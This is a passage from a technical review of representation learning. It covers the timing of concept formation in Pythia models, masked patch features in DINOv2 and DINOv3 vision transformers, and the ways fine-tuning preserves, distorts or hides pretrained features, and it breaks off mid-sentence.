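Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics of single tokens and short sequences, four concerned grammar, such as part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. For each concept, they compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. They counted the two as simultaneous if they were within half a checkpoint interval of each other.

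| Event used for Concept Energy | Model | Before the rise | Same time | After the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First clear peak | Pythia-410M | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| First clear peak | Pythia-1B | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest peak | Pythia-410M | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest peak | Pythia-1B | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Half of the total reached | Pythia-410M | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Half of the total reached | Pythia-1B | 4 | 5 | 3 |

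The first two rows support the idea that the loss concentrates on a concept before the concept becomes easy to read. The other rows show how much this order depends on the chosen event. About 45% of the single-layer curves have more than one peak, and choosing the first peak favours an early date. In Pythia-1B, for example, the energy for token frequency peaked early, fell and rose again. The probe score for token frequency stayed high after its initial rise, so a score can stay stable while the loss's concentration on a concept changes.

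Even a consistent order would not show that the concentrated gradient causes the concept to become readable. Squaring a gradient discards its sign, so if half the examples push a representation up along some direction and half push it down equally hard, the squared gradient is large but the average push is zero. The loss can also be sensitive to a direction because later layers already use it, rather than because the model is still learning it. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. The two events could also share a cause, such as the learning rate, which rises during Pythia's first 1,430 steps.

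In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy did not signal the change earlier than the probe. The energy peaked at about step 357 and the probe improved fastest at about step 297, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy improved fastest later, at about step 1,414. A slow output layer of the kind He and colleagues describe could explain this delay even if the hidden layers learned nothing more.

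To test causation directly, researchers could block the gradient along a concept's directions during the first peak and check whether the concept becomes readable later than in a control run that blocks the same number of random directions.

### Stability across seeds and models

Most of these dates come from a single training run of each model, so they could be due to chance in the starting weights or data order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty runs, with ten random seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and which data went into each training batch.

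They trained probes for seven properties, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. At every model size, the scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. Most then levelled off, though some declined in the smaller models. The directions that the probes relied on turned fastest around step 2,000 and then gradually settled, much as the crosscoder features did. The probe scores of different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99 over training.

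This correlation is strong evidence for shared timing but weaker evidence for a shared order. It pools all seven properties and all checkpoints, so curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off at similar heights will correlate strongly even if two properties swap places in the order. All the runs also used the same training settings, so the learning-rate schedule could explain part of the shared timing.

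Two of the ten runs at the largest size broke the pattern, with sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. At the four smaller sizes, accuracy on later tasks fell somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so small models can lose abilities as pretraining continues. Runs with different seeds also gave different answers to multiple-choice questions, even on the same schedule. Their agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

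In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different language models learn skills in the same order. They gave models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, 91 small tasks such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93, even though the families differ in training data. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to words and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation.

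The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They argue that a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. Tasks that a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking, so part of the correlation may come from models failing at the same tasks.

Some of the tasks combine two others, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then in capitals. If models build skills from parts, they should not learn a combined task before its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, models learned the combined task before one of its components, and in three they learned it before both, so models usually follow this order, but not always.

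These tasks measure answers, which depend on the output layer as well as on hidden features. But Liu and colleagues also linked the tasks' learning curves to hidden states. For each task, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that it answered correctly. They then predicted a combined task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages, with a mean *R*² between 0.68 and 0.84 across models.

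The two studies mostly cover different parts of training. Liu and colleagues sampled a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens. Pythia reaches 20 billion tokens at around step 10,000, and most of the probe scores in *PolyPythias* have levelled off by then, so Liu and colleagues' ranking provides little evidence about the order in which features form between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Crosscoders can track features through that period within one run, but matching individual features between runs is harder because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

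## Distortion in vision features: local detail degraded or masked

Besides adding, keeping or weakening features, training can distort a representation by adding or strengthening structure that corrupts or covers other information. The best evidence comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and keep one vector for each square (the patch features), plus one for the whole image. Outlining or locating an object depends on the patch features, so tests that only measure how well a network identifies what an image shows can miss damage to them.

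Distorted information may be masked or gone. Suppose each patch vector has two coordinates, one for content (1 for cat, −1 for grass) and one that training has added for position (3 on the left of the image, −3 on the right). A cat patch on the left is then (1, 3), a cat patch on the right is (1, −3) and a grass patch on the left is (−1, 3). Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is −0.8 for the two cat patches and 0.8 for the two patches on the left. A program that groups similar patches will therefore put the left cat patch with the grass. Multiplying the position coordinate by 0.1 changes the similarities to about 0.83 and −0.83, so the cat patches now match, which shows that their content was masked rather than gone.

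Researchers can test whether information is masked or lost by rescaling or removing the added structure and measuring again. If the score recovers, the information was already there, provided the correction could not have supplied it. If the score stays low, the information may be gone, or the correction may have missed whatever hides it. A linear probe recovers the content perfectly in both versions of the example because it can ignore position, so masking mainly harms methods that compare vectors directly.

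### High-norm patches and registers

DINOv2 outperformed its predecessor DINO on many tasks, but it did badly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing patch features. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the problem to about 2% of patches, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others'. In the largest DINOv2 model, these patches emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They appeared mostly in plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

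The researchers then trained linear probes on single patches of each kind.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The pixels of high-norm patches were also harder to reconstruct from the patches' features. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network takes patches that hold little information about their own part of the image and reuses them to store information about the whole image.

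To give the network somewhere else to put that information, they added a few extra vectors, called registers, to the input. Registers don't correspond to any patch, and their outputs are discarded. A DINOv2 trained with four registers had no high-norm patches, and LOST's score with it on VOC07, a standard set of photographs, rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The score is the share of images in which the predicted box and a real object's box overlap by at least half of their combined area. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell slightly with registers.

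Ordinary patches predicted position about equally well with registers (65.8%) and without them (66.3%). The damage was therefore confined to a few patches, but these were enough to disrupt a method that compares every patch with the others.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result on the largest DINOv2, with a wider gap in predicting position (45.5% against 7.6%). They also found high-norm patches in some small models, so model size alone does not explain them. Networks that shrink the grid of patches from layer to layer behaved differently. In one, the high-norm patches predicted position perfectly but were worse than ordinary patches for recognising the object.

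Most of the local content of a high-norm patch seems to be gone by the output, but the weights can still produce it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP drive the high norms. They added a blank vector to the input, copied these neurons' peak activations into it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The high norms moved to the blank vector without retraining. Applied to a large DINOv2, the same method raised LOST's score on VOC07 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. The loss therefore happens each time the network processes an image.

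Jiang and colleagues also moved high norms onto patches where someone had written a misleading word over an object. This reduced how often the word fooled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the word (7.6%). They infer that the network loses a patch's content at this point and does not transfer it elsewhere. But the experiment measures only the effect on CLIP's answer, and Darcet and colleagues' probes could still recover some position information from high-norm patches.

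Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, trace these patches in DINOv2 to a direction that the network's weights strongly amplify and repair them with light fine-tuning.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) give a dissenting account in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of the smallest DINOv2 and report that high-norm patches carry texture and background. Switching off the five most active features in these patches barely changed the network's output, while switching off the top five in registers changed it by 48%. But Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in that model, so the patches treated as high-norm, the longest 2% of its vectors, may be ordinary ones. Switching off the five least active register features also changed the output by 47%, so the 48% change is weak evidence about what the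 most active features represent.

### Long training and Gram anchoring

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has registers, and the lengths of its patch vectors stayed stable throughout training, but its patch features still deteriorated. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, was trained for a million steps. Its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but its accuracy at segmentation (labelling every pixel) peaked at about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level.

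At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to any chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to it as well. The similarity between the patch vectors and the whole-image vector rose gradually over training. Patches become harder to tell apart as their vectors move towards the same vector. For example, two unit vectors at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding a third unit vector, at right angles to both, to each of them raises it to 0.5.

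DINOv3's developers countered this with Gram anchoring, which adds a term to the loss. Let *X* be a table with one row per patch, each row being that patch's vector scaled to length 1. The Gram matrix *XX*ᵀ then lists the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The added term is

‖*X*ₛ*X*ₛᵀ − *X*₉*X*₉ᵀ‖²,

where *X*ₛ comes from the network in training and *X*₉ from an earlier checkpoint whose patch features were still good.

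This term constrains the relations between patches, so individual feature vectors may change as long as those relations stay the same (*GramLoop*, 2026). For example, if a matrix *Q* rotates every vector in the same way, then (*XQ*)(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, and the term does not change. Tying each vector to its earlier value would also have restricted what the network had since learned about whole images.

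The developers introduced the term only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within another 10,000 steps. On ADE20K, a standard segmentation test, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint received images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same remedy, taking its anchor from before its patch features began to degrade.

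Such a fast repair suggests that much of the local structure had survived, but it does not show whether the structure was masked or gone. Gram anchoring retrains the network to match similarities from an earlier checkpoint, so it could restore information that the later network had lost.

### Recoverable appearance and matching across views

"Local detail" covers at least two abilities, which can change in opposite directions. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet at four sizes. One network in each pair used only DINO's image-level loss, while the other added iBOT's patch-level loss, which hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's output for them. DINOv2 and DINOv3 use both losses.

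To measure appearance, the researchers trained linear probes to predict six descriptions of each patch, including its average colour, edge directions and texture. To measure matching, they enlarged a small crop of an image and found the most similar patch in the full image for each patch of the crop. A match counted as correct if it lay inside the cropped region. The table shows how adding the patch-level loss changed the last layer.

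| Network size | Matching accuracy | Appearance scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | −11.8 points | Small, mixed changes |
| Base | −16.9 points | Small, mixed changes |
| Large | +3.3 points | All six lower |
| Huge | +4.0 points | All six lower |

Adding the loss improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every model size, so those tests would not have revealed either problem. In the two smaller models, a probe could still recover appearance but direct comparison of patches failed, which is consistent with masking. Weng and colleagues did not test this by rescaling the features. In the two larger models, the lower linear scores show only that appearance became harder to read.

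Weng and colleagues then tried Gram anchoring with two anchors. In the base-size network, an anchor from an earlier checkpoint of the same run raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, and an anchor from the network without the patch-level loss raised it to 40.8%. Appearance scores hardly changed. In the large network, the anchor without the patch-level loss improved all six appearance scores but made matching worse. They suggest that anchoring passes on the anchor's weaknesses along with its relations. Similarities within one image also do not guarantee that patches will match across two views.

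### A pattern that appears even on noise

White noise contains no objects and no spatial structure, so any orderly pattern in a network's response to it must come from the network. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, used this to find added structure without having to guess what it was. (Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces and other patterns where there are none.)

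Lin and colleagues gave each network one image of white noise and collected the last layer's keys, the vectors that its attention mechanism uses to compare patches. They found the directions along which the keys varied most and drew each as a map with one value per patch. They used a standard statistic, Moran's *I*, to measure how closely each patch's value resembled its neighbours' values. Starting from the direction with the most variation, they kept every direction up to the first one without a clear spatial pattern.

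This gave 62 directions in the base-size DINOv2 (DINOv2-B) and 13 in DINOv3-B, where they look like smooth waves across the image. On photographs, the 62 directions in DINOv2-B are 8% of the total but account for 53% of the variance between patches, and the 13 in DINOv3-B are 2% but account for 65%. The pattern is much fainter in DINO.

Their correction shrinks these directions to a normal size. If *λ*ⱼ is the variance of the noise response along direction *j*, and *m* is the median variance of the remaining directions, it multiplies each patch's coordinate along *j* by

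*α*ⱼ = √(*m*/*λ*ⱼ).

A direction with 100 times the median variance therefore shrinks to a tenth of its length. Lin and colleagues computed these factors once per network, using only noise, and applied them to every photograph. They tested the corrected features with TokenCut, which finds an object by splitting an image's patches into two groups by similarity. The table gives TokenCut's scores on VOC07, where it reaches 68.7% with uncorrected DINO-B features.

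| Change to the features | DINOv2-B | DINOv3-B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7% | 42.5% |
| Shrink the directions found on noise | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Shrink as many random directions | 39.9% | 42.6% |
| Remove as many of the largest directions found on photographs | 30.1% | 59.1% |
| Train with registers | 49.0% | Already has them |

The correction closes most of the gap between DINOv2-B and DINO, and nearly all of it for DINOv3-B. The choice of directions matters. In a control, removing the largest directions found on photographs hurt DINOv2-B, probably because some of them help distinguish objects. Registers helped DINOv2-B only a little, so the pattern is largely separate from the problem of high-norm patches.

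Lin and colleagues also induced the failure in DINO-B by adding DINOv3-B's noise pattern to its keys. When the pattern's share of the variance was close to its share in DINOv3-B, object discovery fell to DINOv3-B's level. Shuffling the pattern across patches before adding it did just as much harm, so the damage comes from how much of the variance these directions take up, regardless of the pattern's spatial arrangement.

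Part of the pattern was already known as a bias towards position. *INSID3* (2026) reports that DINOv3's patches tend to match patches at the same coordinates in other images, and removes the bias by deleting directions estimated from an image without content. According to *Lens* (2026), this correction alone improved the matching of object parts between photographs by 1.4 to 6.6 points. The bias is surprising because *What DINO saw* (2026) notes that DINOv3 encodes position by a method that should keep position out of the features.

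### Was the object information lost?

For DINOv2 and DINOv3, the recovery shows that the information TokenCut needs was masked. The correction is a fixed, reversible rescaling that uses no photographs or labels, so it could not have added information about the objects. In DINOv3-B, the attention head with the smallest share of the pattern, used alone and without correction, found objects in 71.5% of held-out images, compared with 67.8% for all the heads after correction.

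A linear probe for segmentation on DINOv3-B scored 51.7 on ADE20K both with and without the correction, as we would expect from a reversible linear change. The information about objects was therefore still in the features, and trained probes could use it, even though object discovery had dropped by more than 20 points.

The size of that drop also depends on how researchers read the features. DINOv3's developers applied TokenCut to the network's outputs instead of its keys and tuned the similarity threshold for each model. With this setup, the full 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 scored 66.1% on VOC07, ahead of DINO-B at 60.1%.

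The recovery does not extend to every kind of local detail. Separating an object from its background requires much less information than recovering the texture of each patch. The recovery also does not explain the decline during DINOv3's long training. DINOv3-B is a smaller network trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one, and its developers saw no such decline in the smaller networks.

### The role of the patch-level loss

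Lin and colleagues measured how much of a network's response to noise is the same for every noise image, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Across 24 networks, those trained with only an image-level loss and those with a patch-level loss both averaged about 0.72 a third of the way through the network. The shared response then faded in the first group, which scored between 0.08 and 0.24 at the last layer, but persisted in the patch-level group, which scored between 0.48 and 0.96.

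Published networks differ in many ways, so the researchers trained two small networks on the same images in the same order, one with only DINO's image-level loss and one with iBOT's patch-level loss added. Within ten passes through the data, the pattern was much stronger in the network with the patch-level loss. That network ended 5.6 points lower on object discovery but classified images by their nearest neighbours more accurately (69.7% against 66.3%). The researchers also continued training a published iBOT network with and without its patch-level loss. Without the loss, the pattern weakened and object discovery ended 8.4 points higher than with it.

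This is good evidence that the patch-level objective keeps the pattern strong, at least in small networks. In the from-scratch training, however, the run without the patch-level loss also had no masked patches, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of masking. Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting a masked patch forces the network to use what it has learned about likely image content, and that this learned content appears when the input is noise, but their experiments don't test this explanation.

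The patch-level loss also does not explain every weakness in DINOv2's patch features. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) corrupted image patches and searched for the closest match to each. DINOv2 did worse than DINO, but iBOT, which is also trained with the patch-level loss, did at least as well as DINO. DINOv2's larger scale and different training data remain possible causes.

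## What fine-tuning preserves, distorts and forgets

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce every feature described so far, so it could in principle undo any of them. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), an early large study, found that fine-tuning changed surprisingly little. The researchers pretrained small networks on handwritten digits one layer at a time, using either restricted Boltzmann machines or denoising autoencoders, and then trained all the layers together on labels.

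### Where a pretrained start leads

Erhan and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments with up to 400 random seeds. With pretraining, test error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from one to four. Without it, error rose beyond two layers, and networks with five layers failed to train.

One experiment examined what the labels changed, using an extended version of MNIST in which a program distorts the original digits to supply almost unlimited examples. A network received 2.5 million updates without labels and then 7.5 million with them. Pictures of what its units respond to looked nearly the same before and after the supervised stage. The first layer changed least and the third most. However, the pictures were compared by eye and came from a single random seed, and many small weight changes can alter a network's answers without visibly altering such pictures.

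The researchers also compared the outputs of 50 pretrained and 50 unpretrained networks during supervised training. They joined each network's outputs for all the test images into one long list of numbers and mapped this list as the network's position in "function space". The two groups started in separate regions and stayed there. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and grew more alike, while the others spread apart.

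Their explanation relies on basins of attraction, which are sets of starting weights from which gradient descent ends at the same minimum. Weights start small, and the S-shaped activation functions of the time are almost linear for small inputs. Early updates enlarge the weights, which makes the network more nonlinear and the error surface more rugged. Later updates therefore rarely leave the basin, and the earliest data have a disproportionate influence. Pretraining puts the network in a basin that suits the structure of the images before it receives any labels.

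Most of the benefit of pretraining must come from the relationships between the weights rather than their range of sizes. Erhan and colleagues tested this by drawing new weights from the same range as the pretrained ones, but independently of each other. A two-layer network that started from these weights had an error rate of 1.69%, compared with 1.77% from ordinary random weights and 1.37% from the pretrained ones.

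Later practice kept the two stages but dropped layer-by-layer pretraining. Deep networks also turned out to be trainable without pretraining, and ones with more than a hundred layers now learn from labels alone. The claim that pretrained and random starting weights lead to different solutions holds only in part. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* describes training the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. The randomly initialized network needed about 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same error. But the two networks' middle layers arranged simple test waves in much the same way, with similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling.

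### Feature distortion in a linear model

Even small weight changes can do harm if they move the features for some inputs and leave the others where they were. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, derived this effect in a two-layer linear network,

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*,

where the matrix *B* turns the input into features and the output layer *v*, called the head, turns the features into a prediction. For a training example with the answer *y* and a squared-error loss, a gradient step changes the features' weights in proportion to

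−(*v*ᵀ*Bx* − *y*) *v* *x*ᵀ.

The first factor is the prediction error. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random head, which makes large errors, so the early updates to the features are large. The last factor is the input. If a direction *u* is at right angles to every training input, then *x*ᵀ*u* = 0 and the features for *u* never change.

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the network has a single feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂. Pretraining has set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1. The right answer is always *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the pretrained feature is already perfect and the ideal head is *v* = 1. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), whose answer is 1. Training can then change *v* and *b*₁ but not *b*₂:

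d*v*/d*t* = −(*vb*₁ − 1)*b*₁,  d*b*₁/d*t* = −(*vb*₁ − 1)*v*.

These rates keep *v*² − *b*₁² constant, and training stops when *vb*₁ = 1. Together, the two conditions determine where each run ends.

| What training changes | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything, with the head starting at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
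| Everything, with the head starting at 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Head first, then everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every run fits the training data perfectly. In the second and third rows, the head has adapted to the altered *b*₁ and no longer suits *b*₂, which stayed at 1. Stopping early would not help, because *v* never equals 1 during training. In the last row, the head is already right when training starts to update the features, so the error is zero and the features do not change.

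Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for training data that does not cover many directions. With good pretrained features and a random head, the fine-tuned network's error on new kinds of input stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound is higher when the starting head is further from the right one. As the pretrained features get closer to perfect, the error from training only the head becomes negligible by comparison. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on familiar inputs, because it can adjust the features to fit them.

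### Training the head first

They then tested deep networks, most of them pretrained by view-matching or by matching images with captions. After adapting each network to one kind of image, they measured its accuracy on new images of that kind and on ten datasets that differed from it. In one case, the network learned from sketches and then had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

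| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of image | Average accuracy, different datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on only two of the ten datasets that differed from the training data, and both had been designed to resemble the originals closely. The gap was widest for the network trained on sketches, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and head-only training 79.7%. As in the linear model, stopping early was not enough for full fine-tuning to catch up. Even when the researchers used the ten datasets to choose the stopping point and learning rate, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training.

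Training the head first did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all ten datasets that differed from the fine-tuning data. On images similar to the fine-tuning data, it did worse in one case, classifying satellite photographs (51.8% against 56.5%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for this task, so changing them more would help.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features. On an animal dataset, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for different ones. Features for the different images moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%, whereas in the linear model some directions do not move at all. A deep network uses the same weights for many inputs, so fitting the training data also changes the features of other images. The evidence for the remedy is stronger. Training the head first reduced the movement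 to 0.0011 and 0.0009, and accuracy improved on both kinds of image.

The head had learned only from familiar images, so the lower accuracy on different images does not show that fine-tuning destroyed information about them. In the two-coordinate example, a new head trained on (0, 1) would immediately give the right answer for that point.

### Thin changes in language models

Language models often keep most of their pretrained features too. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant and colleagues (2020) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning. The top layers changed most, and the model kept its linguistic features. Learning to parse sentences altered most of the network, while learning to answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another changed far fewer layers. Fine-tuning also had less effect on the representations of sentences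 unlike the fine-tuning data, as Kumar and colleagues found in vision.

Extreme fine-tuning also changes a model mainly near the output. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on 2,000 examples for 260 passes, until the training loss was almost zero. The model became much worse at assigning probabilities to new text, but the text it generated was less repetitive. Its most likely next token differed from the original model's in 43% of cases. The main geometric change was in the last block, and updating only the last five layers was enough to reproduce the change in how next tokens were ranked. The earlier layers therefore did not need to change, although unrestricted training may still change them.

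Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to an existing ability. They pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly *a*s, then fine-tuned it to count *b*s. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the network could succeed by counting the *a*s and adding one.

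After this training, the network no longer gave the right count for *a*. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, it counted *a*s again and got worse at counting *b*s. In most settings, they could also still recover the number of *a*s with linear probes on the intermediate layers. The probes' accuracy dropped only for a network that had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining and was fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates. Even in this simple task, then, fine-tuning could do more than add a wrapper.

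Jain and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned networks on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If the network had often counted *b*s in pretraining, it recovered the ability to count *a*s within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had rarely done so, recovery took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a network that had never learned to count *a*s. The second result is therefore weaker evidence that the ability was intact.

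The same test was repeated on models that write children's stories, which were fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists and then trained to write them again. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining, because both wrote twists in 12% of their stories before this last round of training. After 30 steps, the first wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, but models fine-tuned in other ways also recovered faster.

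The counting task favoured wrappers, because adding one to an existing count is an easy solution. Jain and colleagues also used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than the pretraining average. Their results leave open whether a wrapper stays thin after longer or stronger training.

### Tests for hidden, distorted and forgotten information

When fine-tuning makes a network worse at something, the cause could be any of three changes, and each calls for its own test.

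| State after fine-tuning | Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden: the network stores the information but its output does not express it | Undo a small part of the weight change | The old behaviour returns without training on old examples |
| Distorted: the features for some inputs have moved relative to others | Train a new readout on the affected inputs, with the features frozen | It does as well as a readout trained on the original features |
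| Forgotten: the features no longer carry the information and the weights no longer help to rebuild it | Try a new readout, then retrain the whole network | The readout fails, and relearning is as slow as in a comparable network that never had the ability |

These tests can mislead. Undoing the whole weight change restores the original network, whatever fine-tuning destroyed, so the test is informative only when a small part of the change is removed. A new readout can fail because it is too simple, as the linear probe does on XOR. Relearning can also be fast because the old task is easy or shares features with other tasks, so its speed should be compared with the control network's.

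What fine-tuning preserves can also change during a single run. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways to write each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these, such as three out of six. The models soon stopped producing the others. But when a deleted variant appeared in the preceding text, the models still represented it almost identically to its permitted synonyms and could still use it to predict what came next. These abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

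Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how updates add up. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate *η*, however large the gradient is. If *t* steps all push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about *ηt*. If the directions are random, most steps cancel and the distance is only about *η*√*t*. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time consistent steps need to move a weight a given distance, and quadruple the time random steps need. At three learning rates, the old behaviour disappeared at the rate expected from consistent steps, and the old representations at the rate expected from random ones.

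In a further test, they changed the training objective so that it stopped penalising a wrong token once its score was low enough. The models then stopped suppressing the deleted variants further, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. This is good evidence that the late loss of the representations comes from random drift rather than continued pressure against the old behaviour. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this loss, while weight decay could make it happen sooner.

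They found a similar sequence in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of real French sentences and of the same tokens in random order began to converge only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before this point, but relearned it much more slowly afterwards. By the relearning test, French was at first hidden and later at least partly forgotten. In larger models for writing code, the two stages appeared only in some cases.

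### Old facts that return without practice

Continued fine-tuning alone sometimes brings hidden information back. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a transformer on short biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, with a separate list of hometowns, employers and other details for each group. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from group B's list. The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As training continued, recall partly recovered, even though group A never reappeared in the data. It then slowly declined.

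They explain the collapse with a simple memory in which a weight matrix turns each question, represented by a vector *k*, into a hidden state *h*. Questions about different people have similar wording, so any two of these vectors overlap by about the same amount, *α*. Learning new facts then moves the hidden state of an old fact *a* at a rate of approximately

d*h*ₐ/d*t* ≈ −*α* × (the average error gradient of the new facts).

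The right-hand side of this expression does not depend on *a*, so all the old hidden states shift by the same amount towards the region of the new answers, and the differences between them remain. The output layer then favours answers from group B's list even when the question is about someone in group A.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, the part of the state specific to each fact shrinks. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs that part to answer correctly, so training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again. Without normalisation, the simple memory collapsed and never recovered. In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

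Palit and colleagues also tried this on OLMo-2 1B, fine-tuning it on new facts and tracking its recall of facts it had already learned. Recall of the old facts collapsed but later recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people. It never recovered when the new facts were the makers of real products, perhaps because the type of maker can be partly predicted from the type of product, so the shared shift stays useful.

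The researchers then took each weight matrix's update and removed the single direction in which it was largest. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the facts were hidden, because the removed part is small and can be chosen without old examples. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than reverse the training.

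### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

How much fine-tuning harms a model also depends on its pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained one scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

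They found that models become more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. A linear network shows why this can happen. Suppose pretraining learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If *σ* is the strength of the next feature, *d* the width of the network and *γ* the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the loss after the noise by about

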